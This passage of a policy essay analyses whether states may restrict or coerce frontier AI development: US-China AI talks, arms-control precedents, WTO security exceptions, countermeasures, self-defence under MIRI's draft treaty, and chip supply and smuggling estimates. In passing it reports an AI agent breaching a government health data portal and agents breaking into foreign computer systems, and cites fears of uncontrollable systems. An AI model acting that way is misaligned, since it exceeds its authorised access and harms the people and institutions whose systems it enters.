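*The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares two rivals accepting such limits to enemies that joined forces against a greater threat, such as Britain and the Soviet Union in 1941, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The paper concedes that the danger from AI is less clear than an invading army, but predicts that it will become clearer. The Chinese example offers little reassurance, because the two sides fought each other again in January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country,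 and resumed their civil war soon after Japan surrendered. An AI agreement would have to last much longer, and some leaders may never believe in the danger.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready for their treaty. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The two governments have begun something like the first step.

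In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also expected a November round (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

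The incident channel still needs rules about when to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one country might warn the other when an AI agent breaks into computer systems there. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

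On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 the two governments had reached a narrower understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

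The Shenzhen understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. As of early December, neither government appears to have reported a separate November round of the dialogue, so the presidents' meeting may have replaced it. Both leaders plan to attend the G20 summit in the United States in December.

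None of this limits compute. Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. But Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the US rule on remote access to chips in third-country data centres, which came out days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

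The next step in MIRI's plan that directly concerns compute is advance notice of large training runs. This would let each side see how fast the other was progressing, but neither government appears to have offered it.

### The arms-control precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty much as MIRI hopes the United States and China will negotiate an AI agreement. They co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. States without nuclear weapons then won several changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith to end the arms race. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Most of the world joined, though France and China stayed out until 1992.

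However, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons before they limited their own arsenals. They began talks on their own weapons in November 1969 and signed the first agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and the other agreement, known as SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. MIRI is asking the United States and China to limit themselves and everyone else at the same time, which is harder.

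SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Developers could similarly get around a FLOP limit by finding better algorithms. This is a good argument for MIRI's research restrictions, although research is much harder to inspect than a missile or a data centre.

Early arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. The two countries did not accept regular inspections on each other's territory until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, fifteen years after SALT I. An AI agreement would need inspectors from the beginning, because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing.

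Institutions can also start work before the great powers settle their rivalry, as the IAEA did. It was eleven years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and it already had inspectors and procedures. Regulators and testing institutes that gain experience with AI now could likewise help the United States and China if the two countries later reached an agreement.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, citing Russian violations, the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. But the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, and a pause on superintelligence of that length would give researchers most of what MIRI wants.

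### The American case for national control

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He thinks centralised, bureaucratic control would stifle innovation. American delegates have also said that the UN lacks the competence to govern AI. Any international regulator would have trouble keeping up with the technology, and one that decided by consensus might leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

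Kratsios's argument about democracy is stronger. He told the Security Council in September that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and urged other governments to do the same for their own people (Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). American voters can remove members of Congress who pass a bad AI law but could not remove the director of an international agency.

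The United States also fears that authoritarian governments would use international bodies to spread censorship and surveillance, a concern its delegate raised when the General Assembly appointed the AI science panel in February. MIRI's draft would do little to ease that fear, because Chinese inspectors could read an American company's training code and refuse to let the company train a model.

National governments can also enforce their decisions, as the US government's June order to Anthropic showed. No international agency has comparable power over a developer. If each government makes its own rules, the others don't have to repeat its mistakes.

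The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied in 2025 that the UN was not trying to regulate AI and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He was right about the science panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can order anyone to do anything. But some people want more international control than that, including MIRI and Bengio, who asked the Council for licensing.

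Washington's domestic alternative relies largely on voluntary commitments from the leading companies. On 29 September 2026, six days after Kratsios addressed the Council, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

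The accord could still help if auditors find problems that a company has missed or hidden. But it does not fit well with Kratsios's argument about democracy, because Congress did not write it and voters cannot hold a company to it. A federal law requiring licences for large training runs would be a much better example of national control, and the American position does not rule one out.

### Harm that crosses borders

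Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios has not explained how sovereignty would protect a country from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help. Australia reported a smaller cross-border incident this year, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia can regulate AI strictly within its borders, but it cannot decide how OpenAI tests its agents in the United States.

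The American government also profits from the companies it would have to restrain. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That is a legitimate concern for an American president, but the value would go mostly to American companies and their investors, while people in other countries could bear much of the harm.

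A defender of national control could reply that the American government has good reason to be careful, because Americans would often be the first victims of a dangerous American system. Other countries can ban a model, sue its maker or make an agreement with Washington. The incident channel with China is one such agreement, and it needed no global regulator. But by agreeing to it, the two governments also admit that regulation at home is not enough, since they would have little to tell each other if each could contain every accident.

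The United States once sought limits on a foreign factory because of the harm it caused across the border. Smoke from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and set rules for the smelter's emissions. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, so the case does not support a global regulator, but it does make it harder for the United States to claim that a data centre's effects abroad are no concern of other countries.

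A US–China agreement would give outsiders more protection than this, but little say. If Brazil joined MIRI's treaty, a Brazilian developer planning a run above 10^22 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and Brazil would have no vote on the limits. Scher and colleagues reply that power over the agreement has to reflect power over AI, and that the council can admit new members. Other states could also raise complaints and attend a review conference every three years. But once Brazil had joined, the council could amend the treaty without its consent, so Brazil would have to bargain before it signed, as the states that improved the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

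The other danger is that one of the two powers leaves. MIRI's exit rule is far stricter than those in the arms treaties, but a superpower that wanted to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or placing key data centres in third countries. Either might make leaving less attractive, but a government would have to trust its main rival a great deal to let it switch off its data centres.

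Under MIRI's treaty, if the company in Texas trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would use 300 times the limit, and the US government would have a duty to stop it. If Washington did nothing, China could request an inspection. If the United States refused, China would probably prepare to leave the treaty. Under national control alone, American officials would decide whether the run needed a safety check at all, though Australia and China could complain to them.

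## May states coerce others without Council authority?

Governments that objected to an unlicensed training run in Texas could stop selling chips to the company responsible, freeze its money or, in the extreme case, sabotage or bomb its data centre. Whether they may do this without Security Council authority depends on how severe the measure is.

| Measure | Lawful without the Council if | Main source of the rule |
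|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | No treaty forbids the refusal, or an exception applies | WTO agreements and other trade treaties |
| Freezing a state's assets or breaking an agreement | The target broke a legal duty first and the response is proportionate | Customary law, as set out in the 2001 articles on state responsibility |
| Destroying equipment or launching a military strike | It answers an armed attack | Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter |

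### Refusing to sell chips

International law contains no general duty to trade, so a state may lawfully refuse to sell chips to another unless a treaty forbids it. The United States put pressure on Nicaragua by cutting its sugar quota by 90 per cent in the early 1980s and banning all trade in 1985. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this pressure did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But the Court also found that the trade ban violated a friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

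The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods, limits most chip exporters' freedom to refuse trade. Article XI bans export prohibitions and restrictive export licences, and Article I requires members to treat one another's trade equally. If South Korea refused to sell memory chips to American data centres but kept selling them to Japanese ones, it would probably breach both articles. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths after the United States, the EU and Japan complained. These three are among the most likely members of a chip coalition, and in joining one they would be defending the kind of restriction they challenged in that case.

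Article XX of the GATT excuses measures that are necessary to protect human life, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries. The most helpful precedent concerns a similar clause on natural resources. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets drowned sea turtles. It lost at the WTO in 1998, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not others. It won in 2001, after making serious efforts to negotiate and letting countries protect turtles in their own way. A coalition that licensed its own developers, offered talks and sold chips to any data centre with an equivalent safety check would have a respectable case. The coalition would still have to prove that its chip embargo was necessary, which is hard when the worst danger has been predicted but has not yet occurred.

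### The WTO's security exception

Governments that restrict chips usually rely on GATT Article XXI instead. It lets a WTO member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A ban on selling chips to a military laboratory fits the rule on military supplies fairly well, but a ban aimed at a commercial developer in Texas does not, so the governments imposing it would have to show that there was an emergency.

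No WTO panel interpreted this exception until 2019. In 2016, Russia had made Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan enter Russia through Belarus rather than directly from Ukraine. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no jurisdiction because only Russia could judge its own security needs. The United States argued that a panel could not judge such claims, while China thought it could but urged extreme caution.

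Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the ruling. The panel rejected Russia's argument, partly because of what the negotiators had said in 1947. An American delegate had warned then that too broad an exception "would permit anything under the sun". The panel read Article XXI as a series of tests:

- The panel itself decides whether there was an emergency. This means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels are not enough by themselves.
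- The government must have acted during the emergency.
- The government defines its own essential security interests, but in good faith. The less the situation resembles war, the more precisely it must explain them.
- The measure must be a plausible way to protect those interests. If it is, the government can decide for itself whether the measure is necessary.

Russia passed all four tests, because its relations with Ukraine involved armed conflict and the restrictions concerned their shared border. A 2020 panel applied the plausibility test more strictly. It accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after cutting all ties with Qatar, but not that the emergency explained why it had not prosecuted a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels. As a response to dangerous training runs, a ban on advanced chips would easily pass the plausibility test, but a tariff on American cars might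 not.

The harder test for compute controls is whether there is an emergency. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye challenged American tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium at the WTO, whose panels ruled in December 2022. The United States claimed that a worldwide glut of both metals threatened its security. The panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that the glut was not. In all four cases they recommended that the United States bring the tariffs into line with the GATT, according to Third World Network. The same month, another panel found that American concerns about Hong Kong did not justify making the territory's exporters label their goods as Chinese.

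*The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) criticises the steel panel for treating diplomatic efforts to reduce the glut as evidence that there was no emergency. Under that reasoning, a coalition that first tried to negotiate over AI would weaken its own legal case. The United States could point to its incident channel with China as proof that governments were managing the danger. The article also notes that the United States first insisted it owed the panel no explanation and developed its emergency argument only late in the case, a delay that a chip coalition should avoid by publishing its reasons on the first day.

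A General Assembly recommendation could help a state meet the emergency test. In the Russian case, the panel relied on Assembly resolutions as evidence of how serious the situation was. One of them, passed in December 2016 with only 70 votes in favour, 26 against and 77 abstentions, helped Russia win even though Russia had voted against it (WTO, 2019). An Assembly finding that unlicensed frontier training threatened international peace would be similar evidence for a chip embargo, though a panel could still decide that the situation did not resemble a war.

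The recommendation would not bring the embargo under the last part of Article XXI, which protects only action that members take to meet their *obligations* under the UN Charter.

### Appeals into the void

Even a government that loses at the WTO can now avoid a final ruling by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocks every appointment. Kanth (2026) reports in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* that it did so for the 98th time on 23 June 2026, despite a request from 130 members. Once the loser appeals, the WTO can neither adopt the panel's ruling nor authorise the winner to retaliate. According to Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, most panel reports have gone "into the void" this way, and members find it extremely difficult to enforce their rights.

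The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. In February 2026 it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, and on the same day it again blocked appointments to the body that would hear the appeal (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

A coalition could use the same gap. If the United States won a case against a South Korean chip embargo, South Korea could appeal and keep the embargo. But the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Britain have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, so China could get a final ruling against a Japanese or European embargo. The United States stayed out of the arrangement and could not count on such a ruling.

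South Korea would have an even better defence under its own trade agreement with the United States. A footnote to that agreement's security exception requires arbitrators to accept the exception whenever a government invokes it. The footnote follows the American view that each country judges its own security needs, but South Korea could also rely on it against the United States.

Washington would probably respond with tariffs rather than arbitration. The WTO's weakness makes a chip embargo legally safer, but it also leaves the states imposing the embargo less protected from retaliation.

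### Freezing assets and breaking agreements

If the coalition's members went further and froze money that the US government keeps in their central banks, or suspended treaties that give American companies rights in their markets, they would normally be breaking international law. The law excuses such acts only as countermeasures, which are breaches of a duty in response to another state's earlier breach.

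The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally ask the other state to stop its breach and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. The aim must be to make the other state comply. The measures may not involve force, must be reversible where possible, and must end once the other state complies.

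Countermeasures must also be proportionate. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on dams it had agreed by treaty to build on the Danube with Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was a disproportionate response. It would also be disproportionate for a coalition to freeze all American reserves over one unlicensed training run.

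If a chip embargo failed the tests in the GATT, a state could not easily justify it as a countermeasure. WTO members have agreed to use WTO procedures when they retaliate over trade. In 2006 the Appellate Body refused to let Mexico defend a tax on soft drinks as a response to American breaches of a different trade agreement.

### What duty would a reckless training run breach?

If a veto defeated the licensing draft, no rule would specifically require the United States to license training runs. The coalition would need to identify an existing duty that the United States had broken. OpenAI's or Anthropic's conduct would not normally count as the government's, so the breach would be the government's failure to control the company.

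The best candidate is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. An arbitration tribunal applied it to the Canadian smelter in 1941. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice stated it more broadly, as a duty not to knowingly let others use a state's territory for acts that violate another state's rights. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned them.

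The duty requires due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected given the risk and the government's resources, but not the prevention of every accident. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court described a strict standard for the climate because the danger is so serious, and held that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It also held that states owe their climate duties to the whole international community, so a country can demand that another comply even if it is not specially affected itself.

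Applying this to AI raises two difficulties. The Court was discussing the environment, and a model that breaks into foreign computers does not cause environmental harm. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands think it is. The United States and Britain said in 2021 that they did not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule.

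The other difficulty is that by the time a dangerous system has caused serious harm abroad, countermeasures may come too late. It helps the coalition that the Court has enforced the duty to assess a risk even where nobody proved any harm. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had broken the law by starting to build a road along a river on its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental effects, even though Nicaragua had not shown significant damage.

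The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm go further by recommending that states require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, assess the risk and notify countries that might be harmed. This is close to the licensing rule in the vetoed draft. But the articles cover only harm through "physical consequences", and governments have never turned them into a treaty.

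The coalition's best argument would therefore be that the United States let a company carry out an exceptionally risky training run without any serious assessment. A court might accept this argument if experts had warned that the run could produce an uncontrollable system, but it would be much less likely to accept it for every run above 10^26 operations. Even if the coalition won, a procedural failure of this kind would justify only a mild response.

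The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion, which would strengthen the case if the Court found that the duty covers AI. An Assembly resolution calling for safety checks could also influence what counts as reasonable care, though it could not create a breach by itself.

### States that have not suffered the harm

If an escaped American model shut down an Australian hospital, Australia might be entitled to take countermeasures. It is less clear whether Japan or Germany could join in.

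James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on state responsibility, proposed in 2000 that uninjured states could take countermeasures against serious breaches of duties owed to everyone. Several governments objected that powerful states would abuse this right. Article 54 of the final text preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" to end such a breach. It does not use the word "countermeasures", so it leaves open whether these states may take measures that would otherwise be unlawful.

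Some governments have coerced others without Council authority. In 1998 Britain banned flights by Yugoslavia's national airline because of the repression in Kosovo, although its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. The British government argued that President Slobodan Milošević had lost the right to that notice.

State practice has grown considerably since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although Russia had not invaded any of them. Many lawyers see this as strong support for collective countermeasures. But the governments rarely used that term, some lawyers defend the freeze on other grounds, and most countries did not take part. In 2019, Estonia said that uninjured states could take countermeasures in response to cyberattacks, while France said they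 could not.

The Russian case would also be a poor guide to AI. The General Assembly had condemned the invasion as aggression by a huge majority, so there was little doubt about the breach. A coalition acting against the United States would rely on the disputed claims that careless AI development breaks the law and that countries it has not harmed may respond.

Necessity is the one plea that can excuse a state for breaking a duty to another state that has committed no breach. Breaking the duty must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously damage the other state's essential interests. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the owners had already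 given up on the ship, and the oil was visibly leaking. When Hungary pleaded necessity for stopping work on its dams, the International Court of Justice ruled that the environmental dangers it feared were too uncertain. If a government pleaded necessity because it feared superintelligence, the plea would probably fail for the same reason until the government had much stronger evidence.

### Countries that reject economic coercion altogether

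Many developing countries hold that only the Security Council may impose sanctions, and that a rich country breaks the law when it uses trade to force policy changes on a poorer one. They can cite a 1970 declaration, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, that no state may use economic measures to make another give up its sovereign rights.

The UN General Assembly adopted *International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures* (2025) by 116 votes to 51, with 6 abstentions. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the text urges states not to adopt unilateral economic, financial or trade measures that conflict with international law. The EU opposed it, and Norway, Ukraine and several other countries aligned themselves with the EU's *Explanation of vote* (2025).

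The Assembly also calls every year for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. According to the UN, support fell from 187 votes in 2024 to 165 in October 2025, when seven countries voted against and twelve abstained. Most EU governments still vote with Cuba, largely because American law also penalises foreign companies that do business there. The UN's *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo* reports that members reopened the subject in 2026 at Cuba's request, over American objections.

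These votes do not make a chip embargo unlawful, because a customary rule needs general practice as well as votes. The United States, the EU and their allies regularly impose sanctions and vote against declaring them unlawful. Several critics of sanctions also use them. China, for example, restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 during its tariff dispute with the United States. The 2025 resolution also leaves open whether a chip embargo is lawful, because a government that considers its embargo lawful can claim that the text does not apply to it.

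Still, the critics have a good point. When a large economy cuts off a small one, the small country cannot respond in kind and may have had no part in writing the rule it broke. A chip embargo against the United States would be unusual because the target would be stronger than the states imposing it. An embargo against Indonesia or Nigeria over an unapproved data centre would look much more like what the 116 governments voted against.

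Their opposition would also matter if sponsors wanted the Assembly to recommend an embargo. Of the 193 members, 116 voted for the 2025 text and 77 did not. If 40 of those 116 voted against a chip embargo, the sponsors would need 80 votes for a two-thirds majority, more than the other 77 members could provide.

### Force and self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. If the Council has not approved the force, the Charter's only exception is self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks.

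Scher and colleagues nevertheless want self-defence to cover superintelligence. Article XII of their draft treaty starts from the claim that developing it anywhere would threaten everyone, and that countries may have to act first because of its speed. A member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these as narrow, targeted operations for when other methods fail.

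The draft contains more safeguards than the coalition proposal's self-defence clause. Except in emergencies, members must try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. They need credible evidence, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

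These rules might make a strike less reckless without making it self-defence. Countries that accept self-defence before an attack usually require the attack to be imminent. The traditional test comes from an 1837 British raid on the *Caroline*, an American ship supplying Canadian rebels. US secretary of state Daniel Webster insisted that the need must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. The United States and Britain now read this test more loosely and would allow action at the last moment when a defence could still work.

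On that looser view, a country might lawfully strike an AI system that a hostile government was about to use to cripple its power grid and missile warnings. But MIRI mainly fears that developers will lose control of a system, in which case no state intends an attack. When the United States claimed self-defence after destroying Iranian oil platforms, the Court asked in 2003 whether Iran had aimed its attacks at the United States. No government appears to have claimed a right to bomb a neighbour's unsafe nuclear power station in self-defence, although an accident there could kill thousands of its own people.

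The several precedents that Scher and colleagues offer for Article XII give little legal support to coercion without Council authority. The Security Council itself imposed the UN sanctions on Iran that they cite, as well as the sanctions on North Korea that they use to justify attacking a country after it leaves the treaty. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing weapons inspectors, they claimed to be enforcing earlier Council resolutions, but Russia and China rejected the claim. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, so neither has defended its legality.

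The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 are closer to what the draft describes. Both governments claimed self-defence, but Russia, China, Brazil and many others condemned the strikes as unlawful. The most relevant case, which Scher and colleagues do not mention, is Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to build bombs, but the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

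Sabotage by computer can also count as a use of force. The Tallinn Manual, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed machines, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack. An operation that only slowed a training run or locked its operators out might count as a countermeasure, but the attacking state would then need to prove a prior breach of international law by the target state.

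A treaty could let its members agree to strikes on their own territory, somewhat as African Union members have accepted a right of intervention, but even this is doubtful because a treaty cannot override the Charter's ban on force and a government could withdraw its consent before a strike. Article XII would also apply to countries that never joined, and a treaty between other countries cannot change their rights. For the same reason, the middle-power coalition could not make American research legally an armed attack by declaring that its members regard it as one.

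### Kosovo: illegal but legitimate?

A supporter of strikes might accept all this and argue that an illegal attack can still be right. The usual example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which began in March 1999 and was meant to stop Yugoslav forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. The allies did not ask the Council for authority because they expected Russia and China to veto it. Two days into the bombing, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian resolution demanding that it stop. Yugoslavia withdrew its forces after 78 days, and the Council then authorised an international presence in Kosovo.

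An independent commission initiated by Sweden's prime minister concluded in 2000 that NATO's 1999 Kosovo campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission considered it justified because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

Many governments rejected this reasoning. In April 2000 the Group of 77, then made up of 133 developing countries, declared that the so-called right of humanitarian intervention had no basis in the Charter. American and German ministers also denied that Kosovo was a precedent. At a UN summit in 2005, governments agreed that the world should protect people from genocide and other mass crimes, but that any use of force to do so should go through the Council. Russia has since cited Kosovo to defend its annexation of Crimea and its invasion of Ukraine.

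AI would be a weaker case for coercion without Council authority than Kosovo was. In 1999 governments could see refugees crossing the border and had already spent years in failed negotiations. The worst harms from AI are still forecasts on which experts disagree, and talks on limiting compute have not begun. Yugoslavia also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the two countries with the leading laboratories.

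A General Assembly vote might make a strike look more legitimate, but it would not make the strike lawful. Uniting for Peace also does not let the Assembly recommend force against a mere threat.

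## Would controls work if the United States or China refused?

Even a lawful chip embargo can fail, because the United States and China already have millions of AI chips that will keep working after a supplier stops selling. Cutting off new chips and chipmaking equipment would slow either country, and the effect could be large within a year or two. But neither would have to stop training models with more than 10^26 operations, the limit in the licensing draft.

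### How much compute each country has

Governments do not publish counts of AI chips, so researchers infer them from customs records, company accounts and satellite images. In October 2026, the American research institute Epoch AI estimated in its collection of findings, *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate includes the chips China makes itself.

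Other methods give different shares. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* counts known chip clusters, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* and *Hyperscalers control most compute* count the chips that companies own.

| What researchers counted | Date | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Customs records can miss smuggled chips |
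| Known clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Chinese clusters are hard to find |
| Chips that companies own | End of 2025 | 71%, in five companies | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips; owners may keep chips abroad |

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses electricity to estimate that the United States had 67 per cent of the capacity of identified AI data centres in 2024. The American share is fairly consistent across these methods, but the Chinese share is much less certain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. On the first two counts, all other countries together have 10 to 18 per cent. A coalition without the United States and China could license training only on that share.

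### Who makes the chips, and Taiwan's position

The coalition would have a much stronger position in manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Ansari notes that in 2023 the world had fewer than two dozen factories for the more advanced generations of chips. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis with approximate figures, reports that ASML has the whole market for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and that Japan has over 90 per cent of the market for photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing circuits. It also reports that two South Korean companies have about 88 per cent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. American companies earn about 61 per cent of the world's chip-design revenue.

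Taiwan is the most important link in this chain but has the weakest standing in the UN. In 1971 General Assembly resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled Taipei's representatives. Taiwan therefore has no vote in the Assembly, cannot sit on the Security Council and cannot join treaties open only to UN members. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains that even a widely used trade database lists Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). That category led the world in exports of integrated circuits in 2024.

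Taiwan can still restrict exports under its own law. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its control list. That September it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but suspended them two days later. It has much less freedom to act against the United States, because it relies on American protection and, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out, TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. A coalition could reasonably ask Taiwan to tighten its controls on China, but it could hardly ask Taiwan to cut off the United States.

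### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

China has had four years of practice getting around chip controls. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though mismatched records do not prove it.

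Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no limit on how much a customer may rent and no public count of how much Chinese customers use. The US Commerce Department's November rule was meant to restrict these rentals in third countries, but officials will need cloud companies to identify their customers accurately.

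Chinese factories are a much weaker substitute so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies Chinese chips' less reliable software as a separate obstacle.

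A stockpile bought before an embargo could matter more than smuggling during one. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. A government that expected an embargo would therefore buy as many chips as it could during the treaty negotiations.

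### If suppliers stopped selling and servicing

To see what an embargo could achieve, suppose that the main suppliers stop selling chips, memory and chipmaking equipment to one of the two powers, and stop repairing the machines already there. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- The world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the Stanford figure. At 72 per cent, the United States has about 12 million. China has about 2 million, because Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips is about a third of its total. Both countries have more now, since these counts describe roughly the end of 2025.
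- A run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 H100s for ninety days, the earlier estimate for chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed.
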